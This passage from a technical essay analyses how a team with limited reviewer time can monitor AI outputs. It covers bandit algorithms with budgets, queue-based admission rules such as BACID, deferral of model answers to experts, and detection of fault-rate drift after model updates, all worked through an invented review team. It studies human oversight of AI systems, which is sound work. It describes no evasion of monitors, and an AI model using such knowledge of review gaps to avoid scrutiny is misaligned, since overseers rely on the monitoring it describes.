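The theorem doesn't cover a team that reviews 5% of its outputs forever, because that share never tends to zero. The proof's construction is also weaker against such a team, because it would need about as many sections as rounds. Each mistake would then be so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least 61%. This doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. But if a team has a fixed number of reviewers and a growing number of outputs, as in Naito's calculation, the share it reviews does tend to zero.

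### When an agent can learn to ask

The result changes if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm whose total regret and share of questions both tend to zero. It needs several assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows. The class must have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that its policies can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "reject if the score is above c" have a VC dimension of 1.
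- Inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated, so nobody can choose each input exactly. (The algorithm can do without this if the class meets a stricter condition, a finite *Littlestone dimension*.)
- What is safe for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action for x′ on the input x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The paper calls this *local generalization*.

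The algorithm combines Hedge, which limits the number of mistakes, with a test for unfamiliar inputs, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Hedge is a standard algorithm that keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those whose answers differ from the mentor's. It gets the mentor's answers by asking about a random share of inputs, which works much like a random floor. For the test, the agent takes the action it is about to choose and finds the most similar input on which the mentor chose that action. If that input is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help.

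The assumption about similar inputs is the hardest to accept for AI outputs. Changing a single character in a program can make it delete a database. The assumption can hold if the features represent what the program does rather than how its text looks, but someone has to find such features. Without such an assumption, the agent may have to avoid every mistake, and the paper shows that this can be impossible even when the mentor's policy is learnable.

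The algorithm also asks far more questions than a typical review budget allows. With the recommended settings and n features, it asks at random about a share T^(−1/(4n+2)) of all T inputs, in addition to the unfamiliar ones. The invented team produces 3.65 million outputs a year. Over that year, the random questions alone would cover 8% of outputs with one feature and 70% with ten. Even with one feature, the random share falls to 5% only when T reaches 64 million, which would take the team more than 17 years. The theorem shows that an algorithm can, in principle, learn safely while asking about a shrinking share of inputs, but it gives no guarantee to a team that can review 5% of its outputs.

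### Limiting the loss from a single action

Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, present a bandit that needs fewer questions because it promises less. For each input, it finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound and calculates the gap between the highest and lowest plausible rewards of that action. If the gap is at least a threshold Δ, it asks an expert, and otherwise it acts alone. As long as rewards are linear in the features and the confidence sets contain the truth, none of its own actions is more than Δ worse than the best one. The number of questions is at most

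10 × max(1, β) × d/Δ²,

where d is the number of features and β, which measures the size of the confidence sets, grows only like d ln T. The expert's choices are enough for this guarantee, and the algorithm doesn't need to see how they turned out.

In the experiments, the algorithm asked the expert often at first and then less and less. On simulated data with an unreliable expert, the versions that followed the expert's choices earned less total reward than a bandit that never asked, but they avoided that bandit's very poor early actions. On three real datasets, covering robotic food pickup, heart disease and medical images, they did better than the bandit that never asked, whose linear model fitted the rewards badly. The thresholds on these datasets were 0.5 and 0.625, with rewards between 0 and 1, so the guarantee ruled out only very bad actions.

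MixUCB limits the loss from each action, while Plaut and colleagues limit the total. This difference matters little if a mistake means a few missed catches, but it matters a great deal if a mistake could be catastrophic. To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 outputs by limiting the loss from each action, Δ would have to be one in a million. With three features and the smallest possible β, the limit on the number of questions would then be 30 trillion, so it would no longer rule out asking about every output.

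## What if reviewer time cannot be saved up?

The guarantees so far assume the team can use its reviews whenever it likes, but staff reviewers can't save unused hours for a busier day. The team can instead keep outputs waiting in a queue and use the queue's length to decide how selective to be. In the shared example, a rule that uses only the fault rates and the queue still catches about 82 faults a day, compared with 84 for the best policy.

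### Three kinds of limit

The model so far has a *total budget* for the whole period. This fits paid labelling, where a team might buy a month's reviews at once. An *anytime budget* grows steadily, and the team may save reviews but not borrow them. This fits paid labelling when the money comes in instalments. *Perishable capacity* is lost if it isn't used during its shift. This fits staff reviewers, whose roster sets the number of reviews before anyone knows what will arrive. On-call experts' time is also perishable, and their answers may be useless if they come late.

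Suppose the invented team works a five-day week with 500 reviews a day, and on one day 800 type C outputs arrive instead of 400. The table shows the most faults the team can catch in the week if it knows in advance when the surge will come.

| Limit | Surge on Monday | Surge on Wednesday | Surge on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget of 2,500 | 484 | 484 | 484 |
| Anytime budget, 500 more each day | 436 | 468 | 484 |
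| Perishable, 500 each day | 436 | 436 | 436 |

With a total budget, the team reviews all 2,400 type C outputs and has 100 reviews left for type B. With perishable capacity, 300 type C outputs go unread on the day of the surge. An anytime budget helps only if the team expects the surge and it comes late enough for the team to have saved some reviews. If a Wednesday surge is a surprise, the team has already used Monday's and Tuesday's spare reviews on type B, and it catches 436. A team with a total budget could still use reviews from Thursday and Friday and catch 468.

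*Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) requires total resource use after every round t to stay at or below ct, where c is the average allowance per round. For the team, c is 0.05, so it can't review anything before the twentieth output. A simple solution is to run an ordinary knapsack algorithm and skip whenever a review might break the limit. This keeps the algorithm close to the limit, where it often has to skip outputs it would otherwise review. The paper's algorithm, SUAK, uses slightly less than its allowance to build up a reserve.

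SUAK's regret grows like K log T for K arms, measured against the same linear program as for a total budget. With steady arrivals, the ban on borrowing therefore reduces reward only slightly in the long run. But the bound can grow with the cube of 1/δ, where δ is the smallest gap between an arm's average resource use and c. The rule "review C only" uses 0.04 reviews per output, so δ is 0.01 and the cube of 1/δ is a million. In a simulation with 2.5 million rounds, SUAK overtook the simple solution only after about 1.4 million rounds, which would take the team 140 days.

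*Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) studies a more general case in which some actions refill the budget. An anytime budget fits this model if each skip adds 0.05 reviews and each review uses a net 0.95. The algorithm's regret is of order √T when rewards and costs come from a fixed distribution. When rewards and costs can change arbitrarily, the algorithm is guaranteed only a fixed fraction of what the best single action would earn without a budget. For the team, that guarantee is 1/21 of 184 faults a day, or 8.8, slightly fewer than reviewing at the fixed rate catches.

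### Saving outputs instead of reviews

A team that can't save reviews may still be able to hold outputs for later review. After a Monday surge, it could hold the 300 unread type C outputs and review 100 of them on each of the next three days, in place of type B outputs. Each swap gains 0.16 catches, so the week's total rises from 436 to 484, the same as with a total budget. After a Friday surge, the held outputs would have to wait until the next week.

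Short waits help on ordinary days too. Suppose the team must pick one output to review from each group of twenty. About 44% of these groups contain no type C output, and 19% contain at least two. Reviewing the riskiest output in each group catches only 64 faults a day. If type C outputs can wait for the next free reviewer, the team reviews all of them and catches 84 faults a day. Type C outputs then wait, on average, about as long as two reviews take.

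The wait for review grows quickly as reviewers get busier. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models escalations to human operators with the Erlang-C formula, which gives the chance that a new arrival has to wait. Suppose two on-call experts each need half an hour per case on average, and three cases arrive per hour at random. The experts are busy 75% of the time, and the average wait is 39 minutes. A third expert would reduce it to 5 minutes. If the AI system's action becomes irreversible after half an hour, two experts are too few, even though each is free a quarter of the time. *SARC* requires the system to treat an action as denied if no operator can respond in time.

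If work keeps arriving faster than reviewers can do it, the queue grows without limit, whatever order they work in. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer for each period and level of risk. Above that load, the organisation has to slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Naito argues that keeping the backlog bounded requires controlling how much work is admitted, and suggests raising the cost of entry, as a congestion charge does. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) finds a similar limit when the AI's reliability drifts. Beyond a certain combination of arrivals and drift, no policy can maintain safety standards without letting the queue grow endlessly.

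### A model of content moderation

Lykouris and Weng combine a queue with learning in the setting of a social media platform. They cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

In their model, at most one post arrives per period, and the platform sees its type but not its *cost*, the harm it does in each period that it stays up. A harmless post has a negative cost, so removing it is a loss. Each post matters only for a limited *lifetime*. The platform makes three decisions:

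- *Classification*: keep or remove the new post for now.
- *Admission*: send it to the review queue or not.
- *Scheduling*: choose which waiting post the reviewers look at next.

When a review finishes, the reviewer corrects the classification if it was wrong, and the verdict becomes training data. Labels therefore arrive late, and the delay depends on the platform's own choices, because each post it admits lengthens the queue. Standard theories of delayed feedback assume that delays do not depend on the learner's actions.

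Regret in this model must be measured against a benchmark that accounts for when reviewers are available. A single total budget would let December's staff review January's posts, although nobody would still be reading them. Requiring each post to be reviewed in the period when it arrived would rule out a queue. Lykouris and Weng let the benchmark match posts with reviewers inside windows of up to w periods. A window of one period makes capacity perishable, and a window as long as the whole process gives a total budget.

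### The admission rule, step by step

Their rule, BACID, admits a post for review if the loss a review would avoid exceeds the congestion the post would add. To apply it to the shared example, let each output be one period and let a review take twenty periods on average. Suppose that a fault does harm for 10,000 periods, or one day, unless a reviewer stops it, and that withholding a sound output does as much harm as releasing a faulty one.

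1. The rule classifies each type by its average cost. All three types contain more sound outputs than faulty ones, so the team releases everything and reviews afterwards.
2. It calculates the loss from leaving an output unreviewed, which is the expected loss per period times the lifetime. This is 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 for type C, 400 for B and 50 for A.
3. It multiplies this loss by β = 1/√(Kℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ the longest lifetime, and admits the output if the result is at least the number of outputs of that type already waiting. Here β is about 1/173, and the results are 11.5 for C, 2.3 for B and 0.3 for A. The rule therefore admits a type C output if no more than 11 are waiting, a type B output if no more than 2 are, and a type A output only if none is.
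4. A free reviewer takes the oldest output of the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed. All reviews here take equally long on average, so the longest queue goes first.

Type B outputs are common enough to keep their queue at about three. Reviewers therefore review type C whenever more than three of its outputs are waiting, and otherwise mostly review type B. Type A never has the longest queue, so nobody reviews it. On an average day, reviewers check about 390 type C outputs and 110 type B outputs, and catch about 82 faults. A type C output typically waits about 1.5% of its lifetime.

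This is close to the allocation from the linear program, but the rule doesn't need a shadow price, a forecast of arrivals or the number of reviewers on duty. The queue lengths replace the price. The virtual queue in Guo and Liu's algorithm does the same for a total budget, although no output waits in it.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

A short queue turns posts away when a few arrive close together, while a long one makes every admitted post wait. Lykouris and Weng's lower bound comes from a case with one type of post, where a new post arrives every second period on average and a review also takes two periods on average. If the unreviewed loss is 1 per period and the lifetime is 10,000 periods, the average loss per period is at least:

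| Maximum queue length | From posts turned away | From waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 238.1 | 2.1 | 240.2 |
| 100 | 24.9 | 24.6 | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 249.6 | 252.1 |

The best length is about the square root of the lifetime, and the loss at that length also grows like the square root of the lifetime. BACID matches this growth. The next table gives the average regret per period, omitting constants and logarithms except in the lower bound.

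| Policy | What it knows at the start | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing, or admit everything | Costs of each type | At least of order ℓ in the worst case |
| BACID | Costs of each type | w√(Kℓ) + K |
| OLBACID, the learning version | Not the costs | w√(Kℓ) + Kℓ/√T + terms that shrink like 1/T |
| COLBACID, the contextual version | Features of each type, not the costs | w√(Gℓ) + ℓ(Δ + d√(G/T)) + terms that shrink like 1/T |
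| Any deterministic stationary policy | Costs of each type | At least √ℓ/6 in the worst case |

In COLBACID's bound, d is the number of features, G is the number of groups into which the algorithm sorts the types by review speed, and Δ is the largest difference in speed within a group. If T is large and the groups are chosen well, the bound grows like ℓ^(2/3) for any set of review speeds.

Unlike the regret in earlier sections, this average doesn't shrink to zero over time, because the benchmark's posts never wait. Only the loss from learning shrinks. It falls below the unavoidable loss after about ℓ periods if each type is clearly harmful or clearly harmless on average, and after about ℓ^1.5 periods if not. With the team's lifetime of one day, these times are one day and 100 days, again ignoring constants.

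COLBACID is necessary because BACID always admits an output when no other of its type is waiting. With 1,000 combinations of task, user and model version, up to 1,000 outputs could be waiting even if none was urgent, which is two days' work for the team. COLBACID counts all waiting outputs in a group together. The team's reviews all take equally long on average, so COLBACID needs only one group, and β becomes 1/100. With n outputs in the queue, the rule admits a new one if its fault rate is at least n/100. Type B stops entering when more than four outputs are waiting, so the threshold settles near 0.04, which is the shadow price from the linear program. Given the fault rates, COLBACID catches nearly 84 faults a day.

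Limiting the queue also limits how out of date the learner's data can be. Reviewers take each group's posts in order of arrival, so the only earlier posts in the group that still lack a verdict are those in the queue.

### Why fixed thresholds fail

Moderation systems typically remove posts with very high scores, keep those with very low scores and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng test fixed thresholds in a case where one post arrives every period, a review takes two periods on average and all posts look alike. A fixed threshold then admits either every post or none. If it admits every post, the queue grows until posts expire before anyone reads them. BACID admits only the posts that arrive when the queue is short, which is about half of them.

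The invented team would have a similar problem. A threshold of 4% would admit 2,000 outputs a day, and after the first day the newest output would be waiting behind three days of reviews. A slightly higher threshold would admit only type C, which would leave 100 reviews a day unused and still overload the reviewers during a surge.

Average scores also don't show how much a review could change. If every post of some type has a cost of exactly −0.1, the type's average score is close to the border between keeping and removing, but reviewing those posts is pointless because the right decision is already certain.

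Congestion can also affect which outputs reviewers choose to check. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who looks briefly at an AI draft, then decides whether to check it properly. The level of risk that justifies a proper check rises with the harm from delaying other tasks and falls with the harm from a missed error.

### Why optimism is not always enough

In bandits with knapsacks, optimism ensures that a learner tries unfamiliar options. Lykouris and Weng show that optimism can fail when reviews also train the classifier. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but videos have a lifetime 96 times shorter. Even with the most optimistic estimate for videos, the text queue is always longer than the video queue, so reviewers never get to a video. Without any video labels, the system estimates that videos have an average cost of zero and keeps them all. With high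 probability, this continues for the whole process.

Someone who knew the costs would remove every video without review and be right 95% of the time. The optimistic learner also skips video reviews, but it lacks the knowledge that makes skipping them safe. It skips them because it counts only a review's benefit for the current post and leaves out the label's value for later videos.

OLBACID adds a second queue for such labels. An arriving post enters this queue if the queue is empty and posts of its type could plausibly be either harmful or harmless on average. Reviewers take posts from this queue first. It never holds more than one post, so labelling can't cause a backlog.

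### What the simulations found

Lykouris and Weng first tested BACID with known costs for 500,000 periods. Two types of post arrived at rates of 0.2 and 0.4 per period. In each cycle, reviewers could handle 0.45 posts per period for 4,000 periods, then only 0.1 for the next 1,000. With a post lifetime of 500 periods, these settings imply an average loss per period of about 79 without any review and about 17 for the benchmark, which cannot save up reviewer time. Reviewing nothing therefore has a regret of about 61, while BACID's regret stayed close to zero.

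The policies that ignored the queue did much worse than BACID. Admitting only the more common type brought in 0.4 posts per period, but average capacity was 0.38, so about 10,000 posts were waiting by the end. Admitting only the other type left almost half the capacity unused. Another policy in this group knew the arrival rates and staffing and admitted the ideal share of each type. As the lifetime increased from 50 to 500, the regret of these policies generally grew in proportion, while BACID's stayed near zero.

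The second test compared OLBACID with the purely optimistic version over 100,000 periods. Text posts lasted 10,000 periods and videos 1,000, and only text posts arrived in the first 5,000 periods. The optimistic version reviewed no videos, so it left about 36,000 harmful ones online. OLBACID learned early that videos were harmful. Its advantage was greatest at intermediate video lifetimes. If videos expire quickly, misclassifying them does little harm, and if they last almost as long as text posts, the purely optimistic version reviews them too.

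The theory doesn't explain how well OLBACID did in this test. With these settings, its limit on the labelling queue is about 17 million posts, far more than arrived.

### Deferring AI answers to busy experts

Optimism works in a queue if the default decision is fixed. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model whose answer goes to the user unless the system sends the question to an expert. Reviews don't change what happens to unreviewed answers, so the system needs to learn only how often answers at each level of confidence are right. A team that releases every unreviewed output is in this position, while one that blocks some types of output without reading them is closer to Lykouris and Weng's platform.

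The best policy defers a question to a reviewer when the model's chance of being right is below a threshold, which drops as the queue grows. The learning algorithm, KL-PBD, uses a low estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level, which is the same as using a high estimate of the value of a review. This keeps the system from relying on the model's answers at a confidence level after only a few lucky ones.

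Regret here is measured against the best policy with the same queue, so average regret does shrink to zero. For K levels of confidence, total regret is at most of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. It is of order K log T if every level's accuracy is either clearly different from the threshold or exactly equal to it.

Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions, with two small language models. They measured confidence as the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. In each round, the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a question. With these values, the best policy never sends an answer for review if it has more than a 69% chance of being right, even when the queue is empty.

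On the mathematics questions, a rule that trusted the confidence score without adjusting it did about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 rounds. On the medical questions, where the score was a poor predictor of accuracy, the same rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of a less cautious version of KL-PBD. The less cautious version had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and dataset. A team whose monitor is already well calibrated may gain little from learning, but it must still account for the queue.

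### What the models assume about reviewers

Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always sees how harmful a post really is, and Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the right answer. In both models, the relation between what the system can see and the truth stays the same, although Lykouris and Weng let arrivals and staffing vary. Lykouris and Weng also assume that the platform knows each post's lifetime and how long each type of post takes to review, and that a post does the same harm in every period of its life.

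The assumption about reviewer accuracy matters most for the admission rule. If reviewers are always right, the only harm in admitting one more output is that others wait longer. In Turan's model, reviewers become less reliable as their workload grows, so an extra output can also lower the value of every other review. BACID does not account for this effect.

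## What if the outputs change over time?

The best policy in the shared example catches 84 faults a day because the fault rate is 20% for type C and 4% for type B. If a new version of the AI system swapped these rates, the old policy would catch 36 faults a day, while a team that knew about the swap would use all 500 reviews on type B and catch 100. A learner's loss depends partly on how quickly it detects the change. If the budget can be moved across time, there is a second loss that even a learner that detects the change immediately can't avoid.

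### Where change comes from

A new model version changes how often a given type of output is faulty. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* points out that an update can improve a model's coding while making its answers wordier, so one update may lower some fault rates and raise others.

New users change the mix of outputs. If a new customer doubled type C from 400 to 800 outputs a day, type C alone could use up all 500 reviews, even though every fault rate stayed the same. The shadow price would rise from 0.04 to 0.20, and type B would get no reviews. New tasks create types of output for which the team has no record.

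Retraining on reviewed outputs is harder to handle because the reviews cause the change. Suppose developers train the system on the faults that reviewers caught, and type C's fault rate falls to 2% while A and B stay as they were. The daily total of faults falls from 184 to 112, but reviewers following the old policy now catch only 12 a day, down from 84. Moving every review to type B would raise that only to 20. A manager who judged the team by how many faults it caught would think its performance had become much worse.

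*Episodic Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks under Conversion Models* (2025) handles changes that repeat on a schedule by adding the time step to the context, so the learner can keep a separate estimate for each point in the cycle. This doesn't help with unpredictable changes.

### A loss that no learner can avoid

Liu, Jiang and Li (2022), in *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks*, give an example with T rounds, a budget of T/2, one real arm and one null arm. Each use of the real arm uses one unit of the budget and gives a reward of 1 during the first half of the rounds. At the halfway point, the reward changes to either 1 + Δ or 1 − Δ and stays there. The learner may know all of this except the direction of the change.

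Let x be the number of times the learner uses the real arm in the first half, which leaves T/2 − x uses for the second.

- If the reward rises, the best plan saves the whole budget for the second half and earns (T/2)(1 + Δ). The learner earns x + (T/2 − x)(1 + Δ), which is xΔ less.
- If the reward falls, the best plan spends everything in the first half and earns T/2. The learner earns x + (T/2 − x)(1 − Δ), which is (T/2 − x)Δ less.

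The two losses add up to TΔ/2 for every x, so at least one of them is TΔ/4 or more. Choosing x at random doesn't help, because the average losses have the same sum.

This is exactly a choice between "review" and "skip". Suppose a team handles only type C, with 400 outputs a day for thirty days, or 12,000 in total, and has bought 6,000 reviews. The fault rate is 20% for the first fifteen days, then changes to either 25% or 15%. With Δ = 0.05, the unavoidable loss is 150 catches. If the team splits its reviews evenly between the two halves, it catches 1,350 faults if the rate rises, but could have caught 1,500 had it known the rate would rise. If the rate falls, it catches 1,050 instead of 1,200. Learning the new rate the moment it changes doesn't prevent this loss, because the team can no longer change how many reviews it used in the first half.

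### Two measures of change

Theorists usually measure change by adding up the steps from one round to the next. If μₜ is the list of expected rewards of all arms in round t, then

V = Σ ‖μₜ₊₁ − μₜ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the largest difference for any single arm. In the half-time example V is just Δ, however long the process runs, while the loss grows with T. No bound that depends on V alone can therefore keep regret small compared with T. Liu and colleagues add a global measure, the total distance from the average μ̄ over the whole period:

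W = Σ ‖μₜ − μ̄‖.

The half-time example has W = TΔ/2, so its unavoidable loss is W/2. The two measures can differ widely for the team that handles only type C:

| Fault rate over thirty days | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 20% to 25% at half-time | 0.05 | 300 |
| Rises from 20% to 25% on the last day | 0.05 | 39 |
| Alternates daily between 20% and 25% | 1.45 | 300 |

A large V makes the current rates hard to learn, and a large W makes it hard to decide when to use the budget. Liu and colleagues define matching measures for resource use. In the review problem, these stay at zero unless the reviews themselves change, for example because a new version writes longer code that takes longer to check.

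### Forgetting old reviews

Their algorithm uses a *sliding window*, which means that it estimates everything from the last w rounds only. In each round it takes four steps:

1. It averages each arm's rewards within the window and adds a margin for uncertainty. For resource use, it subtracts the margin.
2. It solves the linear program for a single round, with a budget of b = B/T.
3. It picks an arm at random, with the probabilities from that solution.
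4. It records the result, and stops if a budget has run out.

The window length involves a trade-off. With K arms, a window of w rounds leaves an estimation error of about √(K/w) per round, or T√(K/w) in total. Each change also stays in the window for w rounds, which adds up to wV. The sum is smallest when w is about K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3). If resource use doesn't change, the regret is at most of the order

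√(KT)/b + (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + W,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning in a stable world, the second is the cost of tracking changes, and the third comes from spending the budget at the wrong time. If resource use changes too, the bound has similar terms for it, multiplied by a factor that can be as high as 1/b (20 for the invented team).

Liu and colleagues also prove lower bounds. For some problems, every algorithm's regret is at least on the order of the tracking term, and for others it is at least on the order of W. Their algorithm has to know V in advance to set its window, but knowing W would not improve the bound.

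For the invented team, suppose B and C swap fault rates halfway through a month of 300,000 outputs. If the team treats its eight fixed rules as arms, the value of "review B only" rises from 0.0064 to 0.032 catches per output. No rule changes by more, so V is 0.0256. Without the logarithm, the formula gives a window of about 103,000 outputs, or ten days. With the logarithm, the window is longer than the month, so the algorithm would discard no data. The tracking term is about 2,600 catches, but a team that ignored the swap would lose only 960 in the remaining fifteen days.

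Simulations by Liu and colleagues suggest that forgetting old results matters more when an algorithm has already tried both arms many times. In one simulation, with a single budget, two arms swapped their costs halfway through 10,000 rounds. An algorithm without a window did about as well as one with a window, because it had tried the worse arm only a few hundred times and a little new evidence outweighed the old. In a second simulation, with two budgets, the best policy used both arms heavily before the change, and the algorithm without a window adapted much too slowly. The invented team has only one review budget but resembles the second case, because it reviews both B and C every day and builds up a long record of each.

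### What a fixed roster changes

The W term comes from a comparison with someone who can move the budget across time. Proposition 1 of the same paper compares two plans for a person who knows all the rates. One plan spends the same amount in every round, and the other spends the budget whenever it is worth most. With constant resource use, the proposition states that

even plan ≤ free plan ≤ T × (value per round at the average rates) + W ≤ even plan + 2W.

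For the team that handles only type C, when its fault rate rises, the four numbers are 1,350, 1,500, 1,650 and 1,950.

If reviewer time is perishable, the free plan is impossible. With a roster of 200 reviews each day, nobody can catch more than 1,350 faults on average, and a team that uses its daily reviews reaches that number. The comparison that produces the W term no longer applies, and only the loss from learning and tracking the fault rates remains. This is an inference that Liu and colleagues don't draw, but the structure of their proof supports it. The proof first compares the learner with the even plan, which involves only V, and W appears when the proof moves on to the free plan. The regret bound in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* is consistent with this inference, since its benchmark can't use capacity from distant periods and the bound contains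 V but not W.

A fixed roster lowers the benchmark from 1,500 to 1,350 but doesn't catch any more faults. The manager who draws up the roster also still has to guess, since scheduling extra reviewers for the weeks after a release is a bet that fault rates will rise then. If outputs can wait in a queue, or fault rates change in the middle of a shift, the timing of reviews matters again, though on a smaller scale.

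### A roster as a spending plan

Reviewer rosters vary by hour and weekday. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives a *spending plan*, which sets how much of the budget it should expect to use in each round. Platforms such as Meta and Google already give advertisers such plans, based on predicted traffic.

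In their model, rewards and costs may change arbitrarily. Low regret is impossible without a plan, and a learner can guarantee only some fraction of the benchmark's value. If the learner has a plan, its regret against a benchmark that must follow the same plan is of order √T/ρ_min, where ρ_min is the smallest amount the plan allows in any round.

As in the Lagrangian game of Immorlica and colleagues, one learning algorithm chooses actions and a second works against it. Here, the second raises the penalty per unit of resource when use exceeds the plan for that round. The penalty must be able to reach 1/ρ_min to make up for a budget that runs out early. This wide range increases the errors of both algorithms, which is why 1/ρ_min appears in the bound.

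A roster can serve as the plan. If the invented team spreads 500 reviews evenly over 10,000 outputs, each output has an allowance of 0.05 reviews, so ρ_min is 0.05 and the regret is of order 20√T. Over thirty days, 20√T is about 11,000 catches, twice the number of faults in the month. If the best fixed policy keeps its usual advantage of 74.8 catches a day over a fixed sampling rate, its cumulative advantage exceeds 20√T after about two years. The theorem's exact bound has larger constants, and the advantage would take about 7,500 years to exceed just one of its terms.

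An uneven roster makes the bound worse. If the review rate falls to 1% at night, the factor rises from 20 to 100, and if nobody works at weekends, ρ_min is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. For such plans, Stradi and colleagues limit the price and shrink the whole plan slightly, which gives a regret of order T^(3/4). If no more than about √T rounds have too little review time, the learner can skip them and keep the better bound. The team's √T is about 550 outputs a month, or a little over an hour's worth, which is enough to cover a short staff meeting but not a weekend.

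The guarantee also uses a weak benchmark. When the learner sees results only after acting, as in review, Stradi and colleagues prove low regret only against the best fixed strategy that follows the plan. Suppose B and C swap fault rates halfway through a sixty-day period. Both types then average a 12% fault rate over the period, so the best fixed strategy catches 60 faults a day. A team that switched strategies when the rates swapped would average 92. A learner could therefore have zero regret under this theorem and still catch 32 fewer faults a day than that team.

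A roster is also only approximately a spending plan. The learner in the theorem may exceed the plan in some rounds as long as it stays within the total budget, but a team has this flexibility only within a shift.

Much stronger results are possible when the value of each option is visible in advance. *Non-Stationary Online Resource Allocation* (Feng, Jiang and Wang, 2026) shows that one past sample per period is enough to get regret of order √T under arbitrary change, even against a plan made with full knowledge of the future. But this result is for online packing, so it doesn't carry over to review.

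### A test with two model updates

*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* combines a sliding window with a budget in a setting close to AI review. A service sends each request to one of several language models, with shared limits on computing and delay. The paper's method, DR-Sparse, also runs a random share of requests through all the models. These *shadow audits* show what the other models would have done, so they serve the same purpose as a random floor.

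DR-Sparse estimates each model's usefulness and cost from the audits in the window, assuming that only a few features matter and ignoring the rest. It then subtracts a margin from the usefulness estimate and adds one to the cost estimate, and picks the model with the highest usefulness after subtracting its cost at current resource prices. These margins make the estimates pessimistic, so an unfamiliar model gets little traffic until the audits show that it is good, and exploration has to come from the audits.

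If s is the number of relevant features and r the share of audited requests, the regret is at most of the order

w + T√(s/(rw)) + wV + √T.

More audits reduce the second term, so a team that audits more can use a shorter window and recover faster from an update.

The test was a simulation with 4,800 requests and four models. The mix of tasks and the quality of several models changed after 1,600 requests and again after 3,200. All the learning methods started with the same 400 fully audited requests, and the audit rate after that was 28%.

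| Method | Usefulness compared with knowing the true values |
|---|---|
| Window of 700 requests, few features | 97.6% |
| Window of 700 requests, all features | 97.4% |
| Full record, few features | 97.6% |
| Estimates frozen after the first 400 requests | 96.9% |

The window recovered faster after the updates than the frozen estimates did, but the total gain was under one percentage point and keeping the full record did equally well, so this is weak evidence for windows. The changes were also milder than the swap between B and C, after which the old policy catches only 36% of what the best policy would.

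A review team would find it hard to match the 28% audit rate, which is more than five times the invented team's whole review rate. A window of 700 requests contained about 196 audits. With a random floor of 50 reviews a day, the team would need four days to collect that many.

### What a model update should trigger

Suppose B and C swap fault rates after thirty stable days, and the team always favours the type with the higher recorded rate. If the recorded rates cover only a window of recent data, their order reverses once half of the window comes from after the swap. Until then, the team catches 64 fewer faults a day.

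| Method | Time until the team switches | Catches lost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen estimates | Never | 64 a day |
| Full record | 30 days | 1,920 |
| Window of 14 days | 7 days | 448 |
| Window of 2 days | 1 day | 64 |
| Change detector and full reset | Half a day, then a day of relearning | About 85 |

The two-day window does best here. With a random floor, it loses little performance in quiet periods because the three types are easy to rank. Teams with rarer faults or more types need longer windows. Without a floor, all reviews of type A would drop out of the window.

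The last row uses a method from Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*. It runs an ordinary bandit algorithm alongside a change detector, and resets the algorithm completely when the detector raises an alarm. One of their detectors looks at every way of splitting a record of n results into an earlier part of length k and a later part. It raises an alarm if, for any split,

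k × kl(μ̂₁, μ̂) + (n − k) × kl(μ̂₂, μ̂) ≥ ln(n^(3/2)/δ).

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are the averages of the two parts, μ̂ is the overall average, δ sets the tolerance for false alarms, and kl measures how badly one rate fits data produced by another. After the swap, type C's fault rate falls from 20% to 4%. With the paper's setting for δ and a period of sixty days, the alarm goes off after about 190 reviews of type C, or half a day.

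A detector can't find changes in outputs that nobody reviews, so the method also forces some exploration. Under its published schedule, the team would explore only about once every 22 days, which is far too rarely for type A. Reviewing at least 50 randomly chosen outputs a day works better. Of these, 40 would be type A, so if an update raised that type's fault rate from 0.5% to 10%, the reviews would trigger an alarm in about three days. Until then, the team would catch at most six fewer faults a day.

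In simulations of nine kinds of bandit problem without budgets, the method had lower regret than sliding windows, discounting and scheduled restarts, and its lead was largest when changes were rare. Under slow, continuous random drift, it also beat a method that gives more weight to recent data. When the drift was fast, the weighting method did better in two of the three models tested, though it had the advantage of knowing the true amount of variation. Detectors are therefore a good fit for model updates, while windows or weighting are better when rates change constantly.

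Not every automatic restart method works at this scale. MASTER, a prominent one, checks whether results violate the regret bound that its learner would satisfy if nothing changed. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) prove that these checks can't raise an alarm in fewer than 1.24 billion rounds, which would take the team 340 years to produce. *DARLING* (2026) also reports an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound.

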